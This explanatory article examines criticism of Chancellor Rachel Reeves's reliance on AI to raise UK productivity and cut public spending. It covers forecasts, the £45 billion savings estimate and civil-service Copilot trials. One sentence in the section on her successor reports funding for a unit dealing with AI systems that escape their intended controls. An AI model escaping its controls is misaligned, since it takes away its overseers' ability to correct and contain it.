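# Criticism of Rachel Reeves's reliance on AI for growth and public savings

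## What Reeves promised from AI, 2024 to 2026

Rachel Reeves was Chancellor of the Exchequer, the United Kingdom's finance minister, from July 2024 to July 2026. She came into office with Keir Starmer's Labour government and made economic growth her main aim. In March 2026 she named artificial intelligence (AI) as one of three "big choices" for growth, alongside stronger regional economies and closer ties with the European Union. She expected firms that used AI to produce more, which would raise incomes and tax receipts, and public services that used it to do more with the money they had.

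### What a Chancellor controls

A Chancellor sets taxes and total spending in the yearly Budget and, every few years, divides money among departments in a spending review. The Treasury also shapes the laws governing banks, insurers and markets, which the Bank of England and other regulators apply. Reeves could therefore fund AI programmes, influence what the government bought and from whom, and press financial regulators to accommodate the technology.

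The Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, not Reeves, ran AI policy. Peter Kyle held that post until September 2025, and Liz Kendall held it after him. Their department, DSIT, led on AI strategy and housed the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. DSIT would also have been responsible for introducing any law on frontier AI. The Business Secretary was responsible for powers to relax regulations for trials of new products.

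The events of 28 January 2026 show how ministers divided the work. Kendall (2026) made the government's general case in *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, calling AI "the engine of economic power and of hard power". On the same day, Reeves joined Kendall and the Business Secretary in writing to the Bank of England about AI in finance, where the Treasury did have a direct say. Two of the Bank's deputy governors, Breeden and Woods (2026), replied in April in *The Bank and the PRA's response to HMT, DSIT and DBT*.

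### Productivity, the forecaster and the fiscal rules

Productivity growth is the yearly rise in output per hour worked, and over the long run it is the main source of higher incomes. Part of it comes from giving workers more equipment. Another part comes from growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain, which measures how well an organisation combines the two. A hospital adds capital when it buys a second scanner, and raises its TFP when it finds a way to read more scans a day with the same staff and equipment. AI could raise productivity in both ways, since firms have to invest in computing and then reorganise their work around it.

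Reeves (2026) said in *Mais Lecture 2026* that the UK had suffered the sharpest slowdown in productivity growth of any G7 economy since the 2008 financial crisis. She mostly blamed low investment.

Slow growth constrains a Chancellor through the fiscal rules, the government's own limits on borrowing and debt. Healey (2026), who succeeded Reeves, said in *Budget 2026 speech* that the two main rules are that tax receipts must cover day-to-day spending and that government debt must be falling as a share of national output. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's independent official forecaster, tests the Chancellor's plans against both rules for a set future year. It has to forecast productivity to do this, because productivity drives output, which drives tax receipts. Half a percentage point of extra growth each year makes the economy about 2.5% larger after five years, and receipts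 rise roughly in step. A forecast downgrade of the same size removes that money from the plans at once, even though the economy itself has not yet changed.

Reeves had little fiscal room. She raised taxes in both of her Budgets, and in her last major speech as Chancellor, *Rachel Reeves Mansion House 2026 speech*, she said she had inherited a debt interest bill of over £100 billion a year. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) put the headroom under the day-to-day spending rule at only £15 billion for 2029-30. The prospect of faster growth and cheaper services from AI, with no rise in tax rates, had an obvious appeal to the Treasury. But extra growth from AI would add to that headroom only once the OBR had included it in its forecast.

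### Backing the plan and paying for it, 2025

The AI programme began with a strategy that Kyle, not Reeves, had asked the technology investor Matt Clifford to draw up. DSIT published it as the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) on 13 January 2025, and Starmer accepted all 50 of its recommendations that day, according to The Engineer's *PM outlines action plan for artificial intelligence* (2025). Clifford wanted the government to expand public computing capacity for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030. He proposed "AI Growth Zones", where data centres would get faster planning approval and easier access to power, and he urged public bodies to pilot AI products quickly and scale up those that worked.

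Clifford presented all this as a bet. He accepted that nobody could know what AI would look like in ten years, but thought investing too little was much riskier than investing too much. He argued that the country would gain from using existing systems even if progress slowed, and that others would make its decisions if progress continued and it had no stake in AI. Reeves's part in January was a statement of support, carried by Asset Finance Connect, in which she called AI "a powerful tool that will help grow our economy" and said it would make public services more efficient.

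Reeves herself committed money to the plan in the June 2025 Spending Review. Healthcare & Protection's *Spending Review* quoted her announcement of £2 billion "to back this government's AI action plan". Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that £240 million of this went to AISI and up to £500 million to a new Sovereign AI Unit, which was to help British AI companies grow into "national champions". The same settlement funded the twentyfold expansion of research computing.

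Reeves also gave DSIT an extra £1.2 billion for digital projects that cut across departments, bringing that budget to £1.9 billion. Civil Service World reported that the budget covered a government app and digital wallet, replacements for old computer systems, and AI tools for public sector staff. The health service got a separate £10 billion for its digital transformation, much of it for things other than AI. Ministers hoped for shorter hospital waits, quicker planning decisions and a more productive civil service, according to the Spending Review documents. DSIT had already published an estimate that digital technology could yield £45 billion a year in public sector savings and productivity gains.

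The November 2025 Budget contained fewer new AI promises. City AM's *Autumn Budget* noted that the main AI news had come a week earlier, with a £10 billion AI Growth Zone in South Wales, a £100 million promise that the state would act as "first customer" for British start-ups, and £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit. The £500 million matches the sum in the June settlement.

### The Mais Lecture, March 2026

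Reeves made her fullest case for AI on 17 March 2026 in the Mais Lecture, an annual address on economic policy at Bayes Business School in London. She set out three options for Britain. It could "bury our heads in the sand" and let other countries, perhaps with different values, shape and own the technology. It could leave AI to the market, and a very rich few would decide who bore the risks and who took the rewards. Or it could have what she called an active and strategic state, to steer the technology towards the common interest.

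Reeves based her argument for the active state on "securonomics", her wider doctrine that governments in an unstable world should decide which industries to build up and which capabilities to protect. She pointed out that the internet, semiconductors and biotechnology had all come from businesses and governments working together. She thought AI mattered more than an ordinary new product because it was a general-purpose technology that could raise productivity in almost any line of work, and a new way of making discoveries that might speed up innovation itself. She acknowledged public anxiety about jobs and expected "bumps in the road", but said that leadership did not mean waiting for certainty. Clifford had reasoned similarly the year before.

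Put this way, the choice was easy, because few people would argue for ignoring AI or leaving it wholly to the market. Reeves and her critics disagreed mainly within the third option, over how much AI would bring in, how soon, and what else an active state should do about it.

Reeves divided her strategy into four parts:

- **Computing power.** Britain would have enough data-centre capacity to protect sensitive data and avoid depending too heavily on others.
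- **Industry.** The state would back British firms where they had real strengths, among them AI applications, chip design and cyber security. She conceded that the UK could not own every layer of the technology.
- **Adoption.** Firms and public bodies would take up AI faster, and Britain would reach the fastest rate of AI adoption in the G7.
- **Workers.** A training campaign aimed to reach as many as ten million people. Reeves described this part as the most important.

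The adoption target drew the most attention, but Reeves did not say how she would measure it or when Britain should meet it. Her public-sector examples were help with medical diagnosis, personalised teaching plans, and less paperwork for care workers. She gave no savings figure for any of them. She also announced an AI Economics Institute to study AI's effects on productivity and jobs, and said the Business Secretary would legislate for "Growth Labs", where regulators could briefly change rules to test new products.

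Alongside the lecture, the government publicised a "record" £2.5 billion for AI and quantum computing. *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic 'big choices'* (2026) lists about £2 billion of this for quantum technology, including up to £1 billion to buy quantum computers, and the remaining £500 million for the Sovereign AI Fund. The Spending Review had already provided up to £500 million for the same purpose nine months earlier. On these figures, the lecture brought a new target and a clearer strategy for AI but little new money.

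Business groups welcomed it nonetheless. The Confederation of British Industry, an employers' body, praised the support for AI adoption and the use of public purchasing to create early markets for quantum computing. But the CBI (2026) warned that high costs left firms without the money to invest in skills and technology, which was awkward for a policy that depended on firms buying AI. techUK's *Chancellor chooses tech for growth in her second Mais Lecture* (2026) was warmer. The trade association cited polling in which 62% of businesses outside the technology sector called adopting technologies like AI a key priority. Its deputy chief executive, Antony Walker, said success would depend on an energy policy that matched the government's technology ambitions and a "pro-innovation" approach to AI and copyright.

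### The last two speeches

Reeves returned to AI adoption on 9 June 2026, telling business leaders in *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit* that the biggest gains lay in getting AI out of the laboratory and into ordinary workplaces. She cited an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to UK productivity growth over the next decade. She named three barriers: poor access to good data, uncertainty about regulation, and the difficulty of turning new applications into commercial products. She promised investment in data sharing and launched an advisory service in which regulators would explain how existing rules applied to AI, beginning with legal services. Her example for the third barrier was "agentic payments", in which AI software makes purchases on a customer's behalf, and she said the government was upgrading payment systems to support them.

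At the same time, the government's "AI champions", who were industry representatives it had appointed, published adoption plans for their sectors. The Cabinet Office's *AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) makes clear that these were independent recommendations, and they did not bind the Treasury. Starmer had announced a plan for AI hardware that morning, including £400 million to equip a national supercomputer with new chips.

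Reeves could now point to AI projects under way in the public sector. Treasury officials were starting to use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with limited supervision, for coding and analysis. The tax authority was extending its use of generative AI in customer service. In the health service, some of the £10 billion was paying for software that listens to consultations, intended to give staff more time for patients. These projects concerned staff time or quality of service, and Reeves again gave no figure for budget savings.

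Starmer was leaving office when Reeves gave her Mansion House speech to the City of London on 14 July, and she spoke of a platform for "the next Prime Minister". She gave AI less prominence than she had in March and tied it more closely to national security. She said she had changed government purchasing rules so that the state could buy British where security required it, in steel, in shipbuilding "and now for AI".

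### What her successor kept

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026 and appointed John Healey as Chancellor the same day. Reeves left the government, as the Prime Minister's Office recorded in *Ministerial Appointments* (2026). The Institute for Government, a think tank, judged the switch "more continuity than change" in economic policy in *John Healey's speech* (2026).

Within weeks, Healey was plainly continuing Reeves's approach to AI. At the end of August he opened the first contests under a £100 million scheme to buy from British AI start-ups, including one for systems to raise productivity in the health service, as the government announced in *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). In *Chancellor John Healey's Growth Speech 2026*, Healey (2026) kept AISI and the AI Economics Institute, and aimed to have the powers for testing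 new products ready in 2027. Much as Reeves had, he called AI a general-purpose technology that would transform the economy at every level, but he added that he would not let it "proceed with no oversight".

His spending reflected that second thought. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised another £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, £120 million for AISI and £165 million for defences against biological threats. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reported that the Budget on 28 October brought the package to more than £700 million, including £40 million for a unit to deal with AI systems that escape their intended controls. Well over half of the total went on some form of security. The economic case had barely changed, and the Treasury was still quoting the OECD range that Reeves had used in June.

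## Whether AI could raise productivity as soon as Reeves needed

At the AI Adoption Summit, Reeves quoted an OECD estimate that AI could raise Britain's annual productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. This is one of several estimates, the highest of which is more than ten times the lowest. Reeves needed extra tax receipts by 2029-30, the year in which the fiscal rules tested her plans, but the OBR expected most of AI's effect to come later.

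### How economists build the estimates

National statistics do not yet show AI's effect separately, so economists estimate it from individual tasks. They multiply the share of tasks that AI could do or help with by the average productivity gain on those tasks, then by the fraction of this potential that they expect firms to realise within a given period. If AI can help with 40% of tasks, makes each of them 30% more productive, and firms realise a quarter of the potential in ten years, productivity rises by 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.25, or 3%, which is about 0.3 percentage points a year. The gain would double if firms realised half the potential in that time.

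Estimates of AI's effect on productivity multiply the share of tasks it can support by the gain on each task, so small disagreements about either number can produce large ones about the total. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, by four International Monetary Fund economists (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), cites studies in which AI could support from 23% to 80% of tasks, and experiments in which it raised productivity on particular tasks by 15% to 55%. Multiplying the low figures gives a gain of about 3%, and multiplying the high ones gives 44%, before allowing for slow adoption. The published estimates reviewed in the paper range from below 1% to 35% for the cumulative gain in total factor productivity over a decade.

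Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, produced the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that about 20% of tasks were exposed to AI, but that firms would find it profitable to use AI for less than a quarter of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He calculated that cutting labour costs on these tasks by 27%, and so their total cost by about 14%, would raise total factor productivity by 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

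That estimate is now out of date. The 27% came from experiments published in 2023, which used chatbots and coding assistants much weaker than the AI agents firms can now buy. Bellon and colleagues still used the same figure in July 2026, so their results may also be too low. They accepted that current estimates could prove conservative, but their reason was that AI might speed up innovation itself.

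### What the OECD, IMF and OBR expected

The OECD range is for growth in output per hour, averaged over ten years. Bellon and colleagues quoted an earlier IMF estimate that AI could raise the UK's TFP by 0.1 to 0.5% a year in the medium term. In its November 2025 *Economic and fiscal outlook*, the OBR expected AI's contribution to productivity growth to build up to 0.2 percentage points a year by 2030. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reported that the OBR thought AI could add as much as 0.8 percentage points within ten years, with most of the effect in the second half of the decade.

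The IMF range looks much lower than the OECD's partly because it covers only TFP and not the gains from extra equipment. In Bellon and colleagues' model, AI raises TFP by only 1.4% after ten years but total output by about 8%, because firms invest heavily to use it. They cautioned that some of this spending would go to foreign suppliers, so the output figure may overstate the gain to the UK.

| Estimate | What it measures | Extra growth | Period |
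|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | TFP | under 0.07 points a year | average over ten years |
| IMF range quoted by Bellon and colleagues | TFP | 0.1 to 0.5 points a year | medium term |
| Model of Bellon and colleagues | total output | about 0.8 points a year | average over ten years |
| OBR, central forecast | output per hour | 0.2 points a year | reached by 2030 |
| OBR, upper figure reported by Bloomberg | productivity | up to 0.8 points a year | within ten years |
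| OECD | output per hour | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year | average over ten years |

The government also converted the OECD's estimate into "up to £140 billion" by 2035. UK output is about £3 trillion a year. An extra 0.4 percentage points of growth a year for ten years would make the economy 4.1% larger, or about £120 billion at today's size. An extra 1.3 points a year would make it nearly 14% larger, or more than £400 billion. If the economy also grows by 1.5% a year until 2035, 4.1% of it will then be about £140 billion. The government therefore most likely used the bottom of the OECD range, in which case "up to" was wrong. The figure is also for output, of which the Treasury would receive perhaps a third in tax, and for 2035, more than five years after Reeves's fiscal test.

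### The gap before 2030

In November 2025 the OBR cut its forecast of medium-term productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0% a year, which took 1.3 points off cumulative growth over the forecast. The OBR calculated that this could have lowered revenue by around £16 billion in 2029-30 if nothing else had changed. In an economy of roughly £3.5 trillion by then, 1.3 points is about £45 billion of lost output, taxed at about 35p in the pound.

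AI could have cancelled the loss by adding 0.3 points to growth every year from the start of the forecast, on top of the AI gains the OBR had already counted. If those gains rose in even steps to 0.2 points in 2030, they would make the economy about 0.6% larger by then and bring in around £7 billion a year. Reeves's plans already included that money, so AI gains of the size the OBR expected would have given her nothing extra to spend.

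A late start would have made the task much harder. If the additional gains had begun only in 2028, AI would have had to add about 0.65 points a year for two years to recover the lost output by the end of 2029. With the gains the OBR had already assumed, the total would have been close to 0.8 points a year, the most the OBR thought possible by the mid-2030s. The OBR's *Forecasting productivity* (2025) explains why it expected AI to do less for productivity over five years than computers and the internet had done before 2008.

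The downgrade alone did not force Reeves to raise taxes. Higher inflation and wages more than made up for it, so the OBR raised its forecast of receipts by £16 billion before counting any Budget measures. Her headroom still fell from £10 billion to £4 billion because expected spending rose by £22 billion. She then announced tax rises worth £26 billion in 2029-30 and ended with headroom of £22 billion. The BBC's *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year* reported that Reeves answered the lower growth forecasts by saying the government had beaten that year's forecast and "we will beat them again".

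### Whether growth from AI would bring in tax

Even a large gain in output might bring the Treasury less than ministers hoped. In its *Fiscal risks and sustainability* report of July 2026, the OBR warned that AI gains might yield less tax if they went to profits instead of wages. The OBR put the effective tax rate at around 40% on labour income and 17% on corporate profits, so an extra £100 billion of output would yield about £40 billion if it all went to workers and £17 billion if it all went to companies.

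In a £3 trillion economy, each percentage point of national income that moves from wages to profits would reduce tax revenue by about £7 billion a year at these rates. Bellon and colleagues assumed that AI would raise capital's share of income by about ten points in the long run, as automation did in the UK between 1980 and 2014. That would reduce revenue by about £70 billion a year. The 8% of extra output in their model would bring in between £41 billion and £96 billion, depending on who received it. This is only a rough comparison, since the full shift takes 17 years in the model and a government could change tax rates in that time. But it shows how AI could help GDP much more than the public finances.

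Reeves's plans were also exposed to a fall in AI investment. Companies that sell AI, or the chips to run it, have driven much of the recent rise in world share prices, and the Treasury taxes investors' gains. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, listed capital taxes among the main reasons for the forecast rise in receipts, and warned that their yield was highly sensitive to share prices. A crash could therefore reduce revenue years before the productivity gains arrived.

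Higher AI prices could also delay productivity gains. Bellon and colleagues assumed that using AI would continue to get cheaper, but noted that suppliers might keep prices high to recover their investment. They modelled a 25% rise in the cost of foreign AI, which trade restrictions or market power might cause. Gains in total factor productivity after five years fell from 0.53% to 0.08%, and lost output was about £82 billion a year. A somewhat less capable British alternative recovered about half of the lost output. This supports Reeves's case for backing domestic AI firms, though more as insurance against a disruption than as a source of quick growth.

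### Who would gain, and from what

Most British firms that use AI do not yet use it much. The Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, found in its *Macro Outlook Q3 2026* that nearly half of businesses used AI in some form but only about one in twenty used it extensively. Other surveys put the share of firms using any AI at between 30% and 71%, depending on the question and the firms included. The survey with the highest figure, which central banks helped to run, found only a "modest boost" to productivity over the previous three years, according to FM magazine's *Businesses foresee productivity gains as AI adoption accelerates*.

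Small firms seem to be behind in adopting AI. The OBR cited an Office for National Statistics (ONS) survey that put adoption at 30% of all businesses in September 2026. Bellon and colleagues reported that the same survey had shown 34% among firms with at least ten workers more than a year earlier, which suggests that the smallest firms lower the average. Smaller firms also find it hardest to borrow for new technology. Reorganising is expensive for firms of any size. Bellon and colleagues cited an estimate that restructuring costs UK firms 19 months of salary per affected employee, compared with 7.4 months in the United States.

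AI may not help regional growth, another of Reeves's three "big choices". The IMF economists expected the largest gains in finance, business services, IT and pharmaceuticals, and much of that work is in London and the South East. Those industries could raise national productivity while poorer regions gained little.

Giles Wilkes, a former Downing Street adviser, praised the ambition of Reeves's plan but thought it unrealistic to promise that everyone would share the gains. The IMF work supports his doubt. Bellon and colleagues expected higher wages overall, but warned that many displaced workers might earn less and that wealth inequality would probably grow.

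Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, asked in December 2026 what the extra output was for. Faster GDP growth may bring little improvement in the things people care about. Even with AI's contribution, the OBR expected real household disposable income per person in 2030-31 to be only about 2% above its pre-pandemic level.

### The case for more optimism

Some economists thought the OBR was too pessimistic in 2025. City AM's *OBR risks being ‘unreasonably pessimistic’ as Reeves set to be given leeway* reported an analysis that advised against cutting the productivity forecast by more than 0.1 points. *Navigating in the fog*, from the IPPR, a centre-left think tank, argued that the latest data gave no immediate reason to change it. But the OBR had been too optimistic before. The Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* described how productivity had long fallen short of the OBR's forecasts,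 which were then repeatedly downgraded.

Productivity figures have since improved. The Resolution Foundation's *Forget the hype and gloom* used tax records instead of the troubled official labour survey, and found productivity growing by 1.1% a year since the third quarter of 2024. David Milliken of Reuters reported that Bruna Skarica of Morgan Stanley put private-sector productivity growth at 1.8% a year. Skarica expected the improvement to last, partly because Britain has many service industries that might benefit from AI.

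It is much less clear that AI caused the recovery. The OBR compared how fast output per worker grew in different industries between late 2024 and mid-2026 with how fast it grew in the years before the pandemic. Growth rose from 5.6% to 7.6% a year in information and communication, and from 1.1% to 3.7% in professional and scientific services, as one would expect if AI were helping. But it rose almost as much in hotels and restaurants, where AI probably matters less for now. In finance, which the IMF economists expected to be among the main winners, it fell from 2.5% to 0.3%. The Resolution Foundation thought the recovery was genuine but as "mysterious" as the earlier slowdown.

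The IMF economists gave a stronger reason for optimism. Nearly two-thirds of British workers are in occupations exposed to AI, and more than half of those are more likely to be helped by it than replaced. High wages also make saving labour more valuable. In Bellon and colleagues' model, AI raises output by 3.3% within five years, more than twice what Reeves would have needed to offset the 2025 downgrade. They presented this as an illustration, not a forecast, and it depends on firms investing in AI very quickly. In 2025 the OBR, by contrast, left its estimate of the contribution from capital investment unchanged. Much of the disagreement over timing is about how soon firms will invest.

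Policy could bring some of the gains forward. Bellon and colleagues estimated that halving both the effect of uncertain regulation and the wage premium for AI skills would raise the output gain after five years by about two-thirds. Reeves had promised action on both, through her advisory service on regulation and her training campaign. Bellon and colleagues thought the government's strategy covered the right areas but should give these two more priority.

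Economists outside government were also fairly hopeful. In *Results from the UK growth survey 2026*, Lawrence, Serôdio and Stubbs (2026) reported on a survey of more than 100 economists and policy experts for the Centre for British Progress, a think tank. They described respondents as "generally bullish" about AI meaningfully raising productivity before the end of the decade. The think tank chose the respondents, so the survey is not a representative poll of the profession. Respondents' top answers on where ministers should spend political capital were planning reform for housing and faster electricity grid connections.

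### The AI Economics Institute

Reeves responded to the uncertainty with the AI Economics Institute, which she had announced in the Mais Lecture. Its chair was Simon Johnson, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Acemoglu and James Robinson.

Johnson was not an obvious choice to promote the government's optimism. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and Acemoglu argued that new technology does not raise living standards automatically. They thought workers gained when it created new tasks for them and when they had enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. They especially criticised automation, such as self-service checkouts, that replaces workers without making production much more efficient. Their argument is close to Wilkes's objection, and the choice of Johnson suggests Reeves wanted a serious answer to it. The institute, which Healey kept, could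 not speed up the gains from AI, but it could help the OBR judge them by providing better evidence on adoption and wages.

### The autumn 2026 forecast

The share of firms using AI had doubled in two years, but in October 2026 the OBR still expected AI to add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the medium term and still forecast total factor productivity growth of 0.8% in 2030. It did expect slightly more business investment, so it forecast that productivity in 2030 would be about 0.2% higher than it had forecast in March.

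The ONS has also raised its estimate of annual growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4% to 1.0%, mainly because people had worked fewer hours than it had thought. The revision came too late for the October forecast. It may not give the Chancellor any more money either, because, as the OBR pointed out, tax receipts depend on output per worker, which the revision barely changed.

The OBR repeated its 2025 estimate that an extra half a percentage point of productivity growth a year could reduce borrowing by around £50 billion by 2030-31, while a shortfall of the same size could add £40 billion. In the meantime, Healey had to plan on the central forecast, which cut expected growth in 2027 to 1%. Alencar (2026) reported in *Healey faces ‘£11bn hole’ as growth slashed and inflation to rise* that Healey would need another £11 billion to avoid real-terms cuts to day-to-day spending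 towards the end of the forecast period.

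## The £45 billion estimate of public-sector savings

Cheaper public services could help a Chancellor fill a gap like Healey's £11 billion even if the wider economy gained little from AI. Ministers most often cited a figure of £45 billion a year, almost three times the revenue that the OBR thought the 2025 productivity downgrade might have cost. It came from the UK government's *State of digital government review*, published in January 2025, which put the unrealised savings and productivity benefits of full digitisation at "over £45 billion" a year, or 4-7% of public sector spending. Peter Kyle called it a jackpot. By June the figure had changed from a minimum to a maximum, when Clark (2025), in *Digital Technology*, told Parliament that the benefits could be "up to £45 billion".

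### Where the figure came from

The consultancy Bain & Co. delivered the review, according to The Stack, but the £45 billion came from internal analysis by the Central Digital and Data Office, a government unit. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Electronic Government* (2025) split the total into £36 billion from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing fraud, which add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding. The estimate therefore covered all digital technology, including improvements such as better online forms as well as chatbots. But automation made up nearly four-fifths of the total, and ministers expected AI to do much of it.

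Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI and digital government, explained the method to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in April 2025. Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* reported that officials had scaled up an analysis of central government, the NHS and the police to the whole public sector. In its answer, the department mentioned only the civil service as the starting point. Either way, officials extrapolated to schools and councils from organisations that do quite different work.

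The £36 billion was the cautious end of a range that reached £72 billion. That probably explains the "4-7%" figure, since £46 billion to £82 billion is about that share of the £1.2 trillion in annual public spending. Clark set no date for achieving the savings and said officials still had to work out what the projects would cost.

Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told the committee that the method was "perfectly good" but the result was "a guess". She expected some large, easy gains from automating work that did not depend on old systems, followed by many projects with small returns. A team might spend a year and a half on one of these to save 1%, when it could have been doing something else. Richard Pope, a former civil servant, worried that ministers had come to equate AI with savings, when better design and ordinary software could provide some of them.

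The public sector certainly had work to automate, with the tax authority handling about 100,000 calls a day and the driver licensing agency 45,000 letters. Clark promised to strengthen the method and publish peer-reviewed findings.

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs digital work across departments, has since made an estimate for the civil service alone. The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* gives the figure as £6.3 billion a year, of which £1.1 billion is cost reductions and the rest is productivity gains. If the same proportion applied to the £45 billion, about £8 billion would lower budgets. This is a rough guide, because catching fraud saves money more directly than speeding up paperwork does. The government had said only that it expected a "sizable proportion" of the £45 billion to be cashable.

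### What went into the budgets

The Treasury left the £45 billion out of the Spending Review. Asked in April 2025 whether the official forecasts took account of it, Livermore (2025), in *Electronic Government*, called it a long-term potential benefit and said that judging the fiscal effects of policy was the OBR's job. In July, three weeks after Reeves published the review, Jones (2025), in *Public Sector*, explained the omission in much the same way.

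Reeves did set smaller targets that affected budgets. Her first round of savings, in July 2024, relied on simple measures. The Stack reported a 2% cut in administration budgets, worth £225 million a year, and a larger cut in spending on consultants. In March 2025 she said she was confident the civil service could lose 10,000 jobs, and her Spring Statement aimed to cut the government's administration costs by 15% by the end of the decade. A new Transformation Fund was to pay for staff exit schemes and AI projects. The Spending Review then required every department to make savings and efficiencies of at least 5% by 2028-29.

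Jones described investment in digital technology and AI as part of this drive, but did not say how much of the 5% should come from AI. If a department's AI tools saved less than expected, it would still have to meet its target by finding the money elsewhere or doing less. The 5% target therefore posed a greater risk to services than the £45 billion estimate, which departments did not have to deliver.

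### The Copilot trials

The government's best-known evidence on time savings came from a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service gave licences to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations from October to December 2024. Its *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported an average saving of 26 minutes a day, and 82% of users said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot. Ministers called the trial a landmark and its methodology robust.

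The 26 minutes came from a survey that 7,115 people answered. They chose a band for how much time they thought they had saved each day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to more than an hour, and GDS averaged the midpoints, counting the top band as 60 minutes. Respondents could not report that Copilot had slowed them down. They also seem to have been keener than the average licence holder. Only 2% had never used the tool, whereas about a fifth of licence holders were inactive in a typical month. GDS acknowledged that the savings were self-reported and that it could not tell how staff had spent the time.

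The Department for Business and Trade took more care over its own pilot, which ran over the same three months with 1,000 licences. About 70% went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. For one week, 300 of them kept diaries of each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department's report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), counted time as lost if staff had not used the result, or had done the task only because they had Copilot.

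| Task | Average hours saved, as reported | After the adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | -0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | -0.6 |

The department also watched 11 people at work, six with Copilot and five without. The Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 for the others. They made slides faster, but the slides were much worse, and they were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel. With so few people, differences in skill could explain some of these results.

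The department found no robust evidence that time savings led to higher productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. The time savings themselves were close to those in the cross-government trial. Multiplying each adjusted saving by the number of times staff reported the task gives about two hours per diary-keeper over the week, or roughly 25 minutes a working day. The main difference was that GDS asked only how much time people thought they had saved, while the business department also asked whether anyone was getting more done. Productivity gains were not a key aim of its evaluation, however, and it collected little data on them, so its failure to find a gain does not show that there was none.

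A third trial improved on both by using a large comparison group. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 staff without licences, and adjusted for differences in job, grade and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. The department had not assigned licences at random or measured performance beforehand, and the estimate still relied on self-reports. The trial also left out frontline staff such as those in jobcentres.

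All three trials tested a product from late 2024 and early 2025, well before AI agents could take on whole tasks, so today's tools may save more.

### From minutes to money

A civil servant's standard day is 7.4 hours, or 444 minutes. Saving 26 minutes frees 5.9% of the day, and saving 19 minutes frees 4.3%. If employing someone costs £50,000 a year, 5.9% of their time is nominally worth about £2,900, but the department still pays the full £50,000.

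A cash-releasing saving, one that lowers a budget, requires several more steps. The time saved has to be real, and has to remain after staff have checked the AI's work. A manager then has to combine it into the equivalent of a full-time job, which takes 17 people each saving 26 minutes a day. That is easier in a processing centre where everybody handles the same forms than in an office of 17 specialists. The department then has to leave a post empty or remove it, and cover the cost of licences, training and any redundancy payments, before the Treasury can reduce the budget.

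In the DWP trial, 89% of users who saved time put it into other work, and many said they used it to improve quality or plan ahead. Some staff in the business department's pilot used the time they saved for training or a lunchtime walk. The public may well benefit from better work or less tired officials, but neither gives the Chancellor money to spend.

Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown chairs the Public Accounts Committee, which examines value for money in government. In the House of Commons' *AI efficiencies* (2026), he pressed the Cabinet Office's top official on how officials had arrived at the "curiously specific" 26 minutes, how the time would turn into benefits, and whether these would outweigh the costs of licences, security, maintenance and training.

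### The Ada Lovelace Institute's objections

In a broader argument for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI and data on society, Sumedha Deshmukh and Matt Davies warned that a single productivity estimate could drive decisions worth billions of pounds and lock in technology choices for years (reported in Eichler (2026), *Policymakers urged to scrutinise AI productivity claims*). Their colleague Parker (2026), in *Measuring up*, set out six weaknesses in the research. The institute said it was not singling out particular studies, but several of the objections closely fit the government's evidence.

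Parker criticised researchers for measuring time or costs saved without showing that services improve, and for rarely counting the technology's lifetime costs, which nobody can yet predict well. Clark's explanation of the £45 billion also left out lifetime costs. Parker also criticised surveys that ask people to estimate their own time savings without letting them say a task took longer. The cross-government trial had used such a survey.

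Some researchers break jobs into tasks and use an AI system to estimate which tasks AI could do, often without consulting the people who do the work. GDS used a language model this way to analyse 200,000 civil service job descriptions for its £6.3 billion estimate. The method is cheap and covers far more jobs than interviews could, but a job description may leave out much of what makes the work difficult. Parker recommended testing such projections in real workplaces and having staff review them.

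The institute also objected that AI companies shape much of the research, that favourable results get the most publicity, and that pilots rarely have follow-up. The objection about company influence applies less to the Copilot trials because departments ran the surveys themselves, although their usage figures came from Microsoft's dashboard. But the two trials published in 2025 lasted only three months, including Christmas.

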